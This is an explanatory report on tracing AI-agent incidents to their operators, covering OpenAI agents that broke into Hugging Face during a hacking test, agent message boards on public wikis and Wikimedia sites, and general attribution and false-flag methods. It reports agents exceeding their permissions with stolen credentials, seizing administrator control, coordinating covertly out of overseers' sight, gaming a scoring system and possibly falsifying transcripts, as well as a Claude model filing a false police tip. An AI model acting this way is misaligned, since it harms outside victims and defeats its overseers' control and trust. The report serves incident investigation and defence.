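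Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

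When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse OpenAI's side of the incident, it ran into the same filters until OpenAI switched them off for it. A victim can't count on getting that exemption. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading analysis. Hugging Face had used a model from a different family, though it did not know this at the time.

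### What only OpenAI had

OpenAI's records identified the models. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased prototype and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders could not have recognised the prototype from its code or commands, because they had no samples of its work to compare.

The developer's records also showed how many agents were involved. Hugging Face refers to "the agent" in its summary. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged through Artifactory, a server from which OpenAI let them install software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used the server as an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They shared credentials, tools and the Modal sandbox, so a victim would have had great difficulty separating one agent's work from another's.

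The accounts differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's own report describes the attack similarly. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, thinks most of them were looking for clues to how the scoring system worked. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended and had worked out how to generate the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got those answers. Either motive would lead an agent to search for the same benchmark files, so Hugging Face could not determine the motive from its logs alone.

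Reasoning is not a perfect record of motive, and these transcripts had other weaknesses besides the small falsified passages. Most were missing some of the agent's activity, partly because sandbox resets had erased it. To estimate how much was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board, looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents could also have tampered with the board itself, because they had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy that METR used. METR saw no successful deletions but could not rule them out.

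Hugging Face's logs help fill these gaps. To hide an action against Hugging Face, an agent would have had to remove it from both companies' records, and probably from the Modal sandbox too.

### Joining the two sets of records

Matching records by time works badly when an attack is this fast. On 11 July, the recovered actions came about 11 seconds apart on average. If they were spread randomly through the day, any moment picked from OpenAI's records would fall within ten seconds of a Hugging Face action about 83% of the time by chance. OpenAI's transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

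Times are more useful for excluding suspects and for comparing the overall course of events. A run that ended on 10 July cannot have done anything inside Hugging Face's production systems. Messages on the board and the actions Hugging Face recovered both peaked on 11 July. OpenAI dates the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 that day. The last action Hugging Face recovered came 57.6 hours later, which fits the company's statement that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days.

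The two companies' records disagree about when the agents took control of the outside sandbox. Dubach reports that, in Hugging Face's timeline, the agents ran their first command with full control at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists their first code execution there at 08:30 and the first confirmation of full control at 11:34. Each company listed the earliest event it could confirm, and the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts may explain the difference. A time zone error probably doesn't, because the differences are not whole hours. An investigator with only OpenAI's table would have dated the start of the agents' activity in the sandbox too late.

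The first real link came on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside hosting service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The responders asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. OpenAI concluded only that the two companies were possibly investigating the same incident.

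That caution was justified. The agents had found 14 credentials of Hugging Face users in a single public dataset, where anybody else could have found them too, so a match on one of those would prove little. A matching secret taken from inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much stronger evidence, because only the intruder, or somebody who got it from the intruder, should have it. OpenAI does not specify which kind the two were.

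Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The account alone was not conclusive, because the agents had accessed it with a login from a public archive of leaked data, which others could also have used. The hostname was better evidence because it belonged to OpenAI, and an owner can recognise such a name even when it may mean nothing to the victim. To leave the same evidence, an unrelated attacker would have needed the same two credentials, the same storage account and a reason to mention OpenAI's internal server.

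The files the intruders accessed also fitted the task. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. A thief or a spy with such wide access would probably have taken more. The choice of files suggests that somebody was testing an AI model's hacking ability, though it does not show which company. OpenAI's table lists a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file that agents brought into OpenAI's systems at 17:28 on 12 July, a few hours after they had downloaded it to the Modal sandbox. Hugging Face could compare the records more closely by searching its logs for a download of that file at the earlier time.

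Matching network addresses also requires the log from the Modal sandbox. Hugging Face's logs could lead to the sandbox, and OpenAI's logs could show its agents contacting it, but only the sandbox's own log connects a particular command from OpenAI with a particular request to Hugging Face. If the customer had deleted the sandbox before Hugging Face retrieved that log, the two companies could still have matched credentials and files, but they would have lost much of the record of the route between them.

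Companies can make such comparisons without exchanging their full logs. A victim can send the developer a time window, hostnames, account names and the hashes of stolen credentials and files. The developer hashes the credentials in its own records and looks for matches. Modern credentials are long random strings, so it is impractical to work them out from their hashes. Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure contained no such list. If the company already had the hostname and storage account by then, sending them to OpenAI on 17 July might have saved three days.

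### Whether the May activity belongs to the incident

In September 2026 Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. That was almost two months before the previously known start of OpenAI's activity against the company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he and others who reviewed the evidence thought this resembled an attempt to find a way in, but stressed that nothing showed a breach. Tom Hegel of SentinelOne said the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's agents "to a tee".

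OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its August report describes an agent that used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential during a training run to look for a missing protein database file. The researchers said the probing seemed to go beyond this. OpenAI also said it had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged.

In its August report, OpenAI writes that it has "no evidence" connecting the activity of 26 May with the attack disclosed on 16 July. On 26 May, agents in another research workload used exposed credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face, through which they could reach other websites. OpenAI's statement does not cover the events of 13 May. On those, 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), a Chinese account of the reporting, states that neither the researchers nor OpenAI had found them to be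 part of the July incident.

The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest, but Wiedermann-Moeller's finding challenges OpenAI's chronology. The August table gives 26 May as the earliest confirmed date on which agents wrote a file to an outside platform. If they sent files to Hugging Face on 13 May, the table's date is 13 days too late. OpenAI may have missed the earlier files or not counted them as files written to a platform. Hugging Face's server logs from May could help settle this, if they still exist.

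Whether the May and July events count as one incident depends on the kind of connection an investigator is looking for. Both had the same operator, but the agents of 13 May were in a training run and those of July were taking a hacking test. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have linked the earlier probing to the later break-in through shared credentials or files.

The May agents may still have contributed to the July attack through training, without taking part in it. OpenAI says the July agents trained while the message board and the unintended route to the internet were available. Willison's timeline dates the start of the prototype's training to 11 June, when it could read messages that earlier models had left. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for improvised communication. Training records might reveal such a link, which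 a search for shared credentials would miss.

The boundary also affects which evidence is kept. 凤凰网 reports that the attorneys general of 15 American states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI read the request as covering only July, it could delete the May records on its normal schedule.

### Delays in detection

OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before the break-in. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After Artifactory failed on 4 July, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

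The responders of 27 June had attributed the suspicious activity to the right test two weeks before the break-in. Their finding did not prevent the attack because nobody treated it as a reason to stop the agents. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. It estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company had already studied this attack when it made the estimate, so the system may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

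The delay is longer when the victim notices nothing. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of cases in which Claude models had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One case was the false tip to Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days. Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted it in July to a site about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam.

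The police therefore had little reason to ask who had sent the tip, and only Anthropic was likely to connect it with a model. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Developers cannot rely on complaints to find such cases. They need to search their own records for actions that changed something on an outside system, such as submitted forms, uploaded files and new accounts, and then tell the site's owner. This search would probably have found the Philadelphia tip within days, because the developer would have a record of the submission whether or not the police noticed it. The search would be harder with tens of thousands of agents that use relays and borrowed credentials, as OpenAI's did, since the log might show only a request to the relay.

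## Identifying AI agents from traces on public websites

On a public website, investigators may have no stolen credentials to match with a developer's records, only posts that anybody could have written and whatever the site recorded about its visitors. In September 2026, four researchers used such traces to identify the operator of thousands of agents without any AI company's help. The agents had turned DseWiki, a German programming wiki with about 20 edits in the previous decade, into a message board.

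### What the researchers collected

After the Hugging Face break-in, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the internet for other traces of AI agents. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), they asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of website agents might be able to post on, and its list included early wikis.

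*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names that the agents chose for themselves. The agents first wrote to DseWiki on 24 May. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, when they began trading answers to timed research questions. An administrator was deleting the pages, but the researchers could rebuild most of them because the wiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters. They could not read the agents' reasoning, which only the developer has. They also could not count the agents exactly, because one agent can use several names and several agents can share one.

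They concluded that the agents were running inside OpenAI, in training or in a test. Three other explanations were possible. Another customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, might have been running a different company's model. An outside user might have been running OpenAI's models. Or an impostor might have planted the clues to blame OpenAI. Here are rough judgments of how probable each clue would be in those three cases:

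| Clue | Azure customer with another model | Outside user of OpenAI's models | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the names mention OpenAI | Low | Medium | High |
| 98.5% of edits come from Azure | Certain | Medium to high | Medium |
| OpenAI's page-reading tool opens the same pages | Very low | High | Low |
| The tasks look like an AI test | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low |
| People visit from OpenAI's addresses | Very low | Medium | Low |
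| The agents stop a day later | Low | Medium | Low |

### The clues in turn

Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that about half the agents' accounts on the wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone can type such a name, and some of these agents also posed as the wiki's administrators. Another company's model could also use OpenAI's name by mistake. Some models have called themselves ChatGPT, probably because their training data included its answers.

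The dates in the names are more informative. Von Arx and colleagues think each agent received a random date as part of its task, which would explain a March date on a wiki that the agents reached in late May. An impostor would have had little reason to invent a mismatched date, but an outside user running a similar test might have produced one.

The researchers attributed about 17,000 of the DseWiki edits to agents, and 98.5% of these came from Azure addresses. They describe OpenAI as the leading AI company most reliant on Azure. But Azure has roughly a fifth of the cloud market, so if someone else had rented the machines, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of seeing Azure addresses. The chance would be higher for users of OpenAI's models, because Microsoft sells access to those models through Azure. The large number of edits adds very little evidence, because whoever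 set up the agents probably chose a cloud provider only once.

Another clue comes from ChatGPT-User, the tool that OpenAI's models use to open web pages. OpenAI publishes the tool's internet addresses. Within minutes of an edit from Azure, one of those addresses usually requested the same page. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from the tool in June. Faking the source address of a web request is impractical because the requester must receive the website's replies to complete the connection, so OpenAI's systems did read the pages. An impostor could have caused this by asking ChatGPT to open them, but would have had to do so about 12,700 times a day. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's models were involved, but it does not show who was running them.

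The posts also showed the agents' tasks. Each agent usually had to answer five questions, such as how common tobacco use was in the United States in 1990. In one example, the agent had 15 minutes 44 seconds for the first question, followed by a break of more than 43 minutes. Later questions had time limits as short as 65 seconds. Many agents received identical questions. Somebody who wanted the statistics would not have worked this way, so the agents were almost certainly in training or in a test. The researchers could not find the tasks in any public test. But other AI developers, universities and testing contractors also write private tests, and a contractor could have been running this one for OpenAI.

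The researchers argue that the agents were not run by an outside customer, because running so many for six weeks would be unusual and expensive for anyone but an AI company. They point out that customers cannot automatically start large numbers of the cloud machines that come with OpenAI's Codex coding tool. The agents had also tried to plant code in the wiki's pages and posed as administrators, and the researchers think OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of these. These arguments make an outside customer less likely but do not exclude one. A company with a large budget could have set up its own machines on Azure, as the researchers acknowledge, and safeguards do not catch everything.

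The last two clues came from people. DseWiki publicly logs its visitors' IP addresses. From 21 June the log included 13 new addresses that a public registry lists under OpenAI's corporate name, and their browsing looked human. Another 42 addresses behaved very similarly, but the evidence for them is weaker because it depends on that similarity. The first version of the report called such addresses "OpenAI-related", while a later one describes them as belonging to OpenAI employees. The registry supports only the first description, since contractors and guests can also use an office network.

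The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days. They stopped on 22 June, a day after those visits began, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. If they had stopped on a random day in those six weeks, the chance of it being the day of the first visit or the day after would be about 2 in 42, or 5%. The timing therefore suggests that OpenAI could switch the agents off. But OpenAI could also have done this if a customer had been running them, by noticing the abuse and blocking the account.

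An impostor would have had to start planting evidence on a site that almost nobody read in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in drew attention to OpenAI's agents. The clues made it very likely that the agents ran on OpenAI's models, and an internal run was the best explanation, but only OpenAI could rule out that an unusually large customer was running them.

### What OpenAI confirmed

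OpenAI did not confirm the finding at first. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that OpenAI told TechCrunch it had not had a chance to examine the report before publication and was reviewing it. The next day, 5 September, OpenAI posted a statement on X about the "wiki incident, where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement in full.

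The words "our agents" in the statement identify OpenAI as the operator. The statement omits the model involved, the names of the sites and when OpenAI found out, though Reuters had reported that officials knew weeks earlier. Nolan reported that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki.

OpenAI's admission is a rare check on an attribution that outsiders made from public traces, but it does not show how often the method works. The case was unusually favourable because DseWiki published its visitors' addresses and had almost no other users who could be mistaken for the agents.

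### Searching for more sites

Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, who later found the May activity at Hugging Face, was sharing further sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, he had given the published posts to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to the volunteer group Swarmchasers, which found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most had only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

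The number of sites reported varied by source. Von Arx told Reuters that her group had credible finds from 23 previously unreported sites and that "we have no idea how much is out there", according to a report on Euronext's news feed. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) gives examples including a high-school chemistry wiki with almost 30 edits and text-sharing sites where agents exchanged more than 100 messages about an Iowa cancer statistics task.

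Searching by names and phrases can lead to circular reasoning. Suppose a volunteer searches for accounts whose names combine "Research" with a date and finds them on 14 sites. All 14 sites have such accounts because the search left out every site that did not, so the volunteer cannot use the names as evidence that the same operator was behind all 14.

The problem gets worse if searchers add phrases from each new site to the next search. The third site may then resemble the second but have nothing in common with DseWiki. Similar page names can also come from similar tasks. Another company's agents, working on timed questions about the same statistics, might well name their pages after the dataset and the date.

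Searchers can avoid this by using some clues to find sites and others to test them. If they found a site by searching for names, they can check its owner's logs for Azure addresses followed by visits from ChatGPT-User. A link to the site in an old DseWiki post would be stronger evidence, because it connects the two sites directly. Posts the server recorded from 4 September onward are weaker evidence than earlier ones, because anyone has been able to download the agents' posts and imitate them since that date.

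To help measure the error rate, the volunteers could run the same search on an equally large control set of pages from 2024, before these agents existed. If that search found five matching sites, about five of the 14 sites from 2026 could also be chance matches.

Some evidence does not depend on the agents' writing style. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. According to Nolan, Vanderbilt's public statistics page recorded the requests, which contained the agents' queries for FBI crime statistics and one person's access key. The FBI could check its own logs for the same queries in the same order and at the same times.

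Site owners often have addresses that volunteers cannot see. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* that OpenAI has since notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects, and that it expects its review to last several months.

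### Wikimedia's attribution

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, could examine its own servers. In Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026), published on 5 October, it attributes three kinds of activity to OpenAI's agents:

- **Edits:** Almost all were tests in practice areas that general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and Wikimedia believes that the agents may have wanted to use the tool to fetch data from other sites.
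- **Attempts on a note-taking service:** Agents tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a public tool that Wikimedia hosts. Other agents used it to write notes about their tasks.
- **Heavy traffic:** Agents made millions of automated requests, downloaded millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches Wikimedia's database of facts.

Wikimedia found no sign that agents had coordinated on its sites or broken into its systems. It also said that investigating and attributing the activity had taken considerable effort.

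Wikimedia opens its statement by saying it "can confirm" activity by OpenAI's agents, but it uses "we believe" when giving details and "likely" when describing the notes on Etherpad. It does not explain how it linked the activity to OpenAI. It published a list of the edits (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*), so outsiders can compare the edits' times and wording with the DseWiki posts. They would need Wikimedia's server logs to check the attribution of the traffic in the same way.

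The traffic is also the hardest part to connect with misbehaving agents. OpenAI openly operates web crawlers and the ChatGPT-User tool, and both have ordinary reasons to visit Wikipedia. An address on OpenAI's published list would show that OpenAI's systems made a request, but not that the request came from an agent breaking its instructions. In 2025, bots of all kinds produced 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic on Wikimedia's sites, so investigators had a lot of other automated traffic to rule out.

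Wikimedia says the agents may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service in May. Even a correct attribution of the queries would not establish this. If the agents sent 300,000 queries, they would have averaged about seven a minute if spread evenly over a month, or 83 a second if sent within one hour. A complicated query can also take far more computing power than a simple one. Wikimedia would need to compare the agents' share of the workload during the outage with the service's normal load.

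OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia and had not verified any link to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. On 12 October, the Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that OpenAI had still not confirmed the attribution. Wikimedia's finding is therefore less certain than the DseWiki one, although Wikimedia had better access to the affected systems.

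### Agent identifiers and signed requests

Wikimedia wants AI companies to make their systems easy to identify, so that website owners can choose how those systems use their sites. Websites already have two limited ways to identify them. Each request normally carries a label naming the program that sent it, but any program can send any label. Some companies also publish the IP addresses their tools use. These addresses are hard to fake, but the lists omit machines that a company rents for other work, such as the Azure machines that edited DseWiki.

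A signed request is more reliable. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets software sign parts of a web request. In 2025 engineers began work on Web Bot Auth, which applies the standard to automated visitors, and OpenAI began signing requests from its ChatGPT agent product. A signed request works as follows:

1. The operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website.
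2. The agent's software, or a gateway that handles its traffic, signs the name of the site it is contacting, the time and an expiry time.
3. The request carries the signature and tells the site where to find the public key.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature and rejects it if it has expired or was made for a different site.

An impostor without the private key could not produce a valid signature. The site can also save the signature as evidence, but it should save the public key too, in case the operator later removes the key from its website. The signature protects only the parts of the request that the software signed. If the software signed only the site's name and the times, the record proves that the operator's agent contacted DseWiki, but not what it wrote there. To prove that, the software would also have to sign a hash of the text.

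An agent identifier could be a number that the developer can trace to a particular model, test run or customer, together with a contact address for complaints. The website would not need the customer's name, because the developer could keep it and release it under a court order.

If the agents had carried signed identifiers, DseWiki's administrator could have learned on 2 June who was responsible. Willison says a moderator first cleaned up the pages that day, three months before the researchers published. The identifiers could have shown whether a customer or OpenAI's own research team was running the agents, and how many agents there were. They would not have shown whether anybody had told the agents to use the wiki, or who should pay for any damage.

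A missing identifier, like a missing watermark, proves very little, because the visitor may be a person, an ordinary script, or an agent whose operator never adopted the system. A website that refused all unsigned requests would also block its human readers, since ordinary browsers do not sign theirs. It could instead let anyone read but require a signature or an approved account for editing. Wikipedia already requires bots to disclose themselves and get approval, but the agents that edited its sister sites and test pages did neither.

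Operators also have to decide where to keep the signing key. An agent that holds the key can leave out the signature or use the key for something its operator never intended. A gateway outside the agent's control can sign everything that passes through it, but not requests the agent sends by another route. If an agent first takes over somebody else's machine, as OpenAI's agents did with the Modal sandbox, the gateway signs only the requests to that machine, and the final victim receives unsigned ones.

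## Weighing the evidence and checking for planted clues

Investigators rarely have a signed request or a matching credential. More often they have a dozen clues of varying quality, some of which the attacker may have planted, and must decide how much the clues prove together. Analysts use several methods to spell out this reasoning so that others can check it.

### Laying out what is known

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes each step of an intrusion as an adversary using a capability, such as malware, over some infrastructure against a victim. It draws these four features as the corners of a diamond. Analysts follow the lines between corners from what they know to what they don't, which the paper calls pivoting. CrowdStrike did this when it followed the attacks on South Korean banks from one internet address to another and found what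 were probably the attacker's personal details.

Each feature has its own confidence value, because an analyst may be sure of the malware but not of the adversary. Caltagirone and colleagues deliberately leave open how to calculate the value. They do not expect analysts to fill in every feature at first, and an empty one shows what to look for next.

In the model, an adversary has an intended goal, which fits AI incidents badly. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents chose the steps, and OpenAI ran the agents without intending an attack. An analyst would have to enter both the agents and OpenAI and explain what each contributed.

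### Rating the sources

The Admiralty system gives each piece of information a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The letters run from A (no doubt about the source) to E (unreliable), and the numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other independent sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that analysts have no basis for judging reliability or credibility, respectively. An A2 report comes from a source whose reliability is not in doubt, but other independent sources have not confirmed it.

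Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses the system in its attribution framework. It gives records from its own monitoring an A by default, and lowers the rating if an attacker may have interfered with the logging. An internet address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and may soon change hands. Analysts can raise the score if, for example, the address is written into the malware's settings and they see the malware contacting it during a live case.

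Unit 42 analysts usually need at least two related events to open an activity cluster, and they normally watch it for six months before treating it as the work of a single actor. Naming a group requires high confidence and several pieces of evidence for each corner of the diamond. A review board drawn from several research teams checks the findings.

Highly rated evidence can still mislead analysts, because an accurate log may record activity that an attacker staged. In November 2012 a European organisation noticed an intrusion by Turla, a group widely believed to be Russian, and began investigating without disconnecting its machines. According to *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016), Turla saw that the responders were close. It used its own malware to install Quarian, a rare Chinese program that contacted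 servers in Beijing, then removed its own malware and erased its tracks. The connections to Beijing were real and the logs of them would have deserved an A, but the responders spent countless hours pursuing a Chinese group.

### Competing hypotheses and levels of confidence

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from collecting support for their first guess. The analyst lists every plausible culprit, including an impostor, then lists all the evidence and important assumptions and judges how well each clue fits each culprit. A clue that fits all of them equally doesn't help choose between them, however striking it looks. The analyst then tries to eliminate culprits and favours the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on one or two clues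 that could be false.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires American intelligence agencies to consider alternatives, though not necessarily by Heuer's method. It also assigns ranges to words for probability, so that "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%.

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgment is. Someone who has examined a coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but does not define the confidence levels. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US government, has explained them in its reports. High confidence generally means good information from several sources. Moderate confidence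 means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced but too thin or poorly corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or its credibility is questionable.

Security companies often give only a confidence level. When CrowdStrike expressed moderate confidence that the attacker in South Korea spoke Chinese, readers could not tell whether the company meant a 60% chance or a 90% chance based on limited evidence. A useful attribution gives both the probability and the strength of the evidence, and names the evidence that would change them.

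### A worked calculation

Analysts can use a likelihood ratio to estimate how much a clue should change their minds. The ratio is how many times more probable the clue is if the suspect is responsible than if not. Suppose Korean text appears in half of the suspected group's malware and in a tenth of the other suspects' malware. The likelihood ratio for Korean text is then 50% divided by 10%, or 5.

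To combine clues, the analyst multiplies the odds before seeing them by each ratio in turn:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

Suppose ten groups are equally likely to have carried out an attack. The odds that a particular one did it are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The analyst then finds three clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 5.

| Situation | Odds after the clues | Probability |
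|---|---|---|
| Three independent clues | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 to 9 | 93% |
| Three clues from one copied module | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Three independent clues that are easy to imitate (ratio 1.5 each) | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 to 9 | 27% |

In the second case, the analyst has found an odd function, an encryption key and a Korean error message, but all three belong to one module and so count as one clue. An analyst who counts them separately will report a suspect as "very likely" when the evidence supports only "unlikely" on ODNI's scale.

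In the third case, the clues are easy to imitate. The suspect still leaves each one half the time, but each now also appears in a third of other attackers' work, so the ratio falls from 5 to 1.5. Three such clues together are weaker evidence than one of the original clues.

The starting odds matter as much as the clues. If the suspect had been one of 100 equally plausible groups, three independent clues with a ratio of 5 would have raised the probability from 1% to only 56%. Analysts seldom have measured frequencies to base these numbers on, so the result is a rough guide. But writing down a ratio makes them consider how often somebody else would leave the same clue.

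### WhisperGate

A clue can be strong evidence on one question and nearly worthless on another, as in the dispute over which unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, was behind WhisperGate. According to Adamov and Carlsson, the attackers posed as Poles by defacing Ukrainian government websites with messages in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. The GRU was far more likely than Polish hackers to target Ukraine's government with destructive malware a month before the invasion. The target and timing are much weaker evidence of which GRU unit was responsible, because more than one could have been given the order.

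CrowdStrike noted within days that the malware resembled NotPetya, a destructive 2017 program by Sandworm, one of the two suspected units. ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm "with varying degrees of confidence", and Adamov and Carlsson did the same in their earlier work because the tactics were similar. Microsoft at first gave the activity a temporary label, then in 2023 attributed it to a distinct GRU group, Cadet Blizzard. SaintBot, a backdoor found among the files linked to WhisperGate, was a better clue for telling the two units apart. Analysts associated it with the hackers CrowdStrike calls Ember Bear, whom the 2024 US indictment placed in Unit 29155.

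Automated tools reproduced the disagreement. Of Adamov and Carlsson's eight classifiers, one gave Ember Bear a score of 92% and another gave Sandworm the same score. The researchers also gave the evidence to ChatGPT, which put Sandworm first at 80%, followed by four other groups at between 55% and 70%. These five probabilities add up to 330%, but the total cannot exceed 100% if only one group was responsible. After the researchers supplied intelligence reports on Ember Bear, ChatGPT ranked that group first at 85%. They present this as an improvement, but the new answer began by treating the evidence as "associated with" Ember Bear, so the model may simply have repeated an answer it had already assumed.

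### Olympic Destroyer

Malware hit the computer systems of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. The official website went down, so visitors could not print their tickets, and reporters lost their Wi-Fi. Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, named the program Olympic Destroyer. It stole passwords, used them to spread from machine to machine, and wiped files.

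Early reports on the Olympic Destroyer malware found possible links to three countries. The New York Times reported traces of Fancy Bear, a Russian group. The security company Intezer found code fragments that it linked only to three Chinese groups, APT3, APT10 and APT12. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) described small but consistent similarities with malware by the North Korean group Lazarus. Recorded Future declined to accuse anyone, warning that a low enough threshold for similarity can support a story about almost any country and that the mixture of similarities might itself be a false flag. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Warn Against Knee-Jerk Attribution of 'Olympic Destroyer' Attack* summarized the code as consistent with Russia, China, North Korea, any combination of them, or none.

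Talos went through the main clues later that month and found an innocent or deceptive explanation for nearly all of them.

| Clue in Olympic Destroyer | Suspect | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Wipes only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as a Lazarus program did | Lazarus | A published report had described the routine |
| Looks for a file called evtchk.txt; Lazarus had used evtchk.bat | Lazarus | The same report had printed the name |
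| Shares 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool | APT3 | Both build on Mimikatz, a public tool |
| Generates encryption keys with a function Intezer had seen only in APT10's malware | APT10 | It was a single function |
| Steals passwords and spreads much as NotPetya did | Sandworm | Other attackers could use the same tools and methods |
| Contains four data structures from public code for EternalBlue, the leaked attack tool that WannaCry used, but never uses them | Sandworm | They may be a trap or the remains of an abandoned feature |

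Kaspersky had found a much stronger clue by 13 February. The program's file-wiping component had exactly the same Rich header, a hidden record of the tools used to build a program, as an earlier Lazarus sample. Security Affairs quotes the company as calling this a "100% match" that had "zero overlap" with any other file it knew, clean or malicious. The header could have led an analyst to blame Lazarus, but Kaspersky's researchers thought it too good to be true and held back from that conclusion.

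They had administrator access to an infected server at a hotel in the Pyeongchang area, and they compared the header with the code it was supposed to describe. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* credits the researcher Igor Soumenkov with noticing the mismatch. The header listed the tools of Visual C++ 6.0, from 1998, and the right number of files for the Lazarus program. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out. It also began with startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces, although the header had no entry for the 2010 tools. The researchers reconstructed the source code, built it with Visual Studio 2010 and got a completely different header, which showed that somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the finished file.

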